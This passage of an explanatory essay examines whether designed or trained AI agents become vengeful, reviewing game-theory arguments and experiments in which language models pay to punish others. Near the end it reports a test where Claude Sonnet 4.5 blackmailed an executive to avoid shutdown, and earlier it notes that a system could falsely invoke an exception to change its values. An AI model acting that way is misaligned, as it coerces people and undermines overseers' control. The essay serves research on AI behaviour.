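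Agents may also disagree about which safer arrangement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other created many more opportunities for safe Pareto improvements in randomly generated games, but tended to make it harder to choose among them. In the chicken example, the players could split the extra value in other ways, and each would prefer a split that gave them more.

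Early decisions could also rule out these methods by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer who forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no one to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach a human. The exception would need careful limits, since a system could falsely invoke it to change its values for other reasons.

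## Would designed agents be as willing to inflict harm as people are?

A designer who can make an agent's threats credible without anger can also choose how severe those threats are. Avengers in Friedman and Singh's trust game keep punishing until further harm is no longer worth it to them. The harm they inflict may be more or less than deterrence requires.

### How much harm deterrence needs

In that game a partner gains 1 by defecting, so he is deterred if he is certain to lose more than 1 when punished. Suppose the punisher again loses 0.5 for each unit of harm inflicted. An avenger with a temper of 1.5 inflicts harm of 3, while a designer could set an agent's punishment at 1.1. Both deter deliberate defection, so the difference matters only when a partner defects by accident. If that happens in 2% of encounters, the avenger inflicts an average harm of 0.06 per encounter and the designed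 agent 0.022. The avenger also loses more by punishing, an average of 0.03 per encounter compared with 0.011.

But the designer has to know how much partners stand to gain. Suppose one partner in ten would gain 2.5 by defecting. A punishment of 1.1 won't stop these partners, and each betrayal leaves the truster 2 worse off, an average of 0.2 per encounter, even before counting what she loses by punishing it. A punishment of 2.6 would deter them too, and she would then lose only 0.026 per encounter by punishing accidents. A designer who cared only about the truster would therefore choose a punishment nearly as harsh as the avenger's.

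Punishment must be even harsher to deter people when offenders often escape. If the truster can punish only a quarter of defections, a partner who defects expects to lose only a quarter of the threatened harm, so the threat must exceed 4. The avenger's punishment of 3 is no longer enough, and her anger at a defector she catches doesn't grow to make up for the three who escaped. A designer might set the punishment at 4.4. The average harm from accidents would still be 0.022, since the agent would punish a quarter as many people four times as hard. But someone who was stuck in traffic could now lose 4.4, more than the 3 an angry person would have taken from him.

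### What people think offenders deserve

People don't seem to set punishments by this kind of calculation. Macé and colleagues quote *Revenge*, a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which cites evidence that people choosing a punishment care more about whether it matches the offence than whether it will prevent future harm. When asked to justify revenge, people do mention deterrence, as the punishers in Zurich did. Jackson, Choi and Gelfand suspect that people often come up with this explanation afterwards, and conclude that deterrence may be one of the least influential immediate motives for revenge.

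They also point out that vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do, which they take as a sign that people don't usually seek revenge for protection. This is weaker evidence, because living among dangerous people could make someone both more frightened and more vengeful.

If nine in ten thieves escape, a calculating agent might need to take more than $2,000 from one it catches with a stolen $200 briefcase in order to deter theft. Most people would think that far too much. But the agent would let a thief go if he couldn't steal again and nobody else would hear about it, even though he might still seem to deserve punishment.

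### Four ways training could produce vengefulness

The designers discussed so far choose exactly how their agents punish. But developers mostly train modern AI systems, adjusting them until their behaviour scores well, and a system trained this way may acquire aims that nobody chose. Macé and colleagues worry that these aims could include a desire to harm others for its own sake. They call any such desire spite, even when it is a response to a wrong, and describe four ways training could produce it.

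The first is spite's value as a commitment device. This is Frank's argument with training in place of natural selection. A system scores higher if others know it is spiteful and give in to its demands.

Rewarding relative success could have the same effect even if nobody can see a system's preferences. Suppose developers train several agents together and keep only the highest scorer. One agent has 50 points, its closest rival has 52, and the rest are far behind. If the first agent gives up 1 point to destroy 5 of the rival's, it wins 49 to 47. It would gain nothing from this if the developers judged each agent by its own score alone.

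A system could also pick up vengefulness by imitating people. If it is trained on examples from someone who often retaliates without benefiting, a desire to retaliate would help it reproduce that behavior. Macé and colleagues note that human negotiators also tend to overestimate the extent to which one side's gain must be the other's loss. A system that copied this mistake might treat ordinary bargaining as a fight.

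Finally, a system might learn something that works in training but leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. Macé and colleagues suggest that disproportionate revenge in humans may be an error of this kind, if vengefulness evolved as a deterrent but sometimes makes people punish far more than is needed to deter others. They also mention that some religions condemn sinners to eternal torment, which would have been hard to predict from evolutionary pressures alone.

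### Punishments that never happen in training

A threat that works perfectly is never carried out, so training may do nothing to make it less severe. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a strategy called grim trigger. An agent using it cooperates until the other player defects once, and then punishes that player for the rest of the game. Two such agents may cooperate throughout training and never punish each other.

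In the trust game, an agent that threatens harm of 2 and one that threatens harm of 200 would earn the same score if nobody ever defected. But an agent loses 100 when it inflicts harm of 200, so if partners defected by accident in 2% of encounters, the second agent would lose an average of 2 per encounter, twice what it earns when a partner cooperates. Developers could therefore discourage extreme threats by adding mistakes to the training games.

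This works only if punishing greatly lowers the agent's own score. If the agent could inflict a loss of 200 by giving up 1, the same accidents would lower its score by only 0.02 per encounter. Training would then do little to correct the threat, however much the other player suffered, unless the score also counted that player's losses.

Macé and colleagues add that training may favour a real desire to punish, because wanting to hurt anyone who defects may be easier to learn than working out what each punishment would achieve. Such a desire could survive where punishment achieves nothing.

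### Removing spite without inviting exploitation

Macé and colleagues suggest changing both how developers score agents and what they train them on. Developers could:

- reward agents partly for benefiting others, and judge them by their own scores instead of their rank
- search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour, and penalise it
- replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills
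- remove games like chicken, which can favour spite, from training
- tell people who provide examples how to avoid teaching spite, and filter out spiteful examples.

Developers would still sometimes want an agent to punish uncooperative behaviour, so they would need tests that distinguish useful punishment from a desire to harm. Changes made early in training also may not last. Macé and colleagues concentrate on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, but acknowledge that researchers may be unable to predict how the motives a system learns early will shape its final goals.

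An agent known to be less spiteful might also be easier to exploit. If its rivals think it will avoid a fight that would harm it, they may offer it worse deals. This matters most if the agent shares human values and its rivals don't.

Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an agent is or may already have committed to a demand. They also think reducing spite is most likely to make a difference when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended. In that case, the agent that gets a worse deal may not share human values. Overall, they consider reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

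The first reply also weakens one of their reasons for expecting spite, because spite is of little use as a commitment device if rivals can't tell how spiteful an agent is. Training could still produce spite in the other three ways. The second reply is less reassuring for a developer who gives an agent good values and then finds that rivals exploit it.

An agent can also resist exploitation without being spiteful. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and so did poorly among hostile players, while Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after being exploited, yet it did better than OpenAI's model when they competed.

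Retaliation in these tournaments meant defecting, which earned 1 point against a defector, whereas cooperating earned 0. The models had instructions to maximise their total score, so they could retaliate without wishing to hurt anyone. The result suggests that an agent needs to respond to exploitation but can do so without holding a grudge.

### When language models can pay to punish

Other experiments let language models punish at a cost to themselves. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving four models descriptions of those people. Each participant saw one player split 30 points with another, either equally or keeping 16 to 20. The participant had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Every game involved new players, so punishing brought no later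 advantage.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more when the split was less equal, and less when they had to give up more points to punish. The models punished a 16–14 split almost as readily as a 20–10 split, so a player who kept one point more than an equal share could lose all 16. The number of points they had to give up also affected the models less than it affected people. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, took more account of this number than the other two did. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, punished more when it had to give up more points.

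Points are worth nothing to a language model, so its indifference to how many it must give up is weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice to hurt someone. The people had little at stake either, since each point was worth only 0.01 yuan.

The models also reported stronger negative feelings about unfair splits than people did, and asking for these reports increased punishment. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that emotion-like processes guide the models' decisions. But asking about feelings might also have drawn attention to the unfairness, or suggested that an angry response was appropriate.

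*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared punishment by victims and by bystanders. The table shows how often six of the models punished in 100 trials.

| Model | As the victim | As a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
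| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

None of these models punished more often as a victim than as a bystander. In Miami, by contrast, victims of a theft often punished the taker and witnesses hardly did. GPT-4o's punishment looks more like rule enforcement than revenge, though differences between the two games might explain part of the gap. Reasoning reduced punishment in both games for the OpenAI and Google models, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished less as a victim and slightly more as a bystander.

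When models can either reward or punish, they choose punishment less often than people do. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. A token spent on a reward gave another agent 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took away 3. The models used between 0 and 0.88 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 for people in the original experiment.

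Llama 3.3 agents punished only about six times for every 100 rewards they gave, yet they contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, compared with 18.3 for people. The high punishment rates in the other two experiments may therefore be partly due to a lack of alternatives to punishment. Pedersen and colleagues made the same criticism of experiments on human bystanders.

### Does their punishment deter?

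Punishment by language models doesn't reliably increase cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models that anyone can download. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game in which an agent could spend one point to remove three from another. In the median model, agents punished in 97% of runs. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data for a comparison, in one case by 53% of each agent's endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

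*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite result. The option to punish raised final contributions in every run. In one of them, contributions without punishment fell from 46% to zero over five rounds. With punishment available, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there without anyone punishing again after the beginning, as should happen when a threat is credible.

The two experiments' results may differ because they used different models or instructions. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, swapping the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A disposition that changes this easily would be a poor basis for a credible threat, since others could not reliably predict it from past behaviour.

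*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) used an automated search to find rules that would help six copies of one model succeed as a group. In the public goods game, the search found a rule telling each agent to contribute everything and to spend one token punishing anyone who hadn't, with a limit of one token per round. Each token took 3 from the target. An agent that withheld its 10 tokens while the others contributed gained 7.5, but would lose 15 if all five others punished it. The threat was enough to deter withholding without any agent having to punish heavily, perhaps because the search scored rules lower when agents spent more on punishment.

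The same rules worked badly after the researchers changed the game so that contributions lost value. The rules still required agents to contribute and to punish those who didn't, even though not contributing was now the sensible choice. A designed agent with no desire for revenge can therefore still do pointless harm if its rules no longer suit the situation.

Agents that wrote their own rules never proposed costly punishment in 30 runs. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to authorise sanctions against their own members. But only ten of those runs used the public goods game, and one rule quoted in the paper imposed a 5% penalty for low contributions, so the agents were evidently willing to penalise one another, even if they didn't propose paying to do so.

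### Is any of this revenge?

Someone who wants revenge should punish more after being punished. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found little sign of this in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. In a public goods game, the punishment an agent received in one round barely predicted the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12.

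An agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) appeared to retaliate. After the experimenters made its opponent break off cooperation by choosing 5.625, the agent raised its own choice to 5. When the opponent made amends in the next round, the agent returned to cooperation. By the paper's formula, the agent's most profitable reply to the betrayal would have been about 4.69, so it gave up a little profit by choosing 5. But if both players have the same formula, 5 is also what two selfish players would choose in a single round, so the agent may have fallen back on that standard solution instead of retaliating.

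Language models may also be reproducing experiments described in their training data. Bin Tareaf tested this by giving twelve models an ultimatum game in which a responder who refused an offer got 40 points out of 100, so refusing any offer below 40 earned more points. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its limit was therefore close to a third of the total, the level below which people often refuse. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Only one of the twelve models, the one trained for reasoning, set its limit at 40.

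Someone who loses all their earnings over a 16–14 split is just as badly off if the model was copying human outrage. But the motive affects what the model would do in new situations. A model that repeats familiar responses may stop punishing when the game looks unfamiliar, whereas one that values harming wrongdoers might look for new ways to do it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against reading intentions or moral reasoning into their models' choices.

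A model's internal activity can provide evidence that its choices alone can't. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then identified the patterns of internal activity associated with each emotion. These patterns affect how the model behaves, whether or not it feels anything. In a test described by The Decoder, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that it had compromising information about that executive. It chose blackmail in 22% of cases. Strengthening the despair pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening the calm pattern made it less common.

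Blackmail to avoid being shut down is a threat made for leverage, so this experiment doesn't show a desire for revenge. Researchers could use the same method in a game like the one in Zurich, where the target never learns he was punished. If strengthening a pattern for anger made a model punish deliberate wrongs more, but not identical losses caused by chance, that would be better evidence of something like vengefulness than a high punishment rate.
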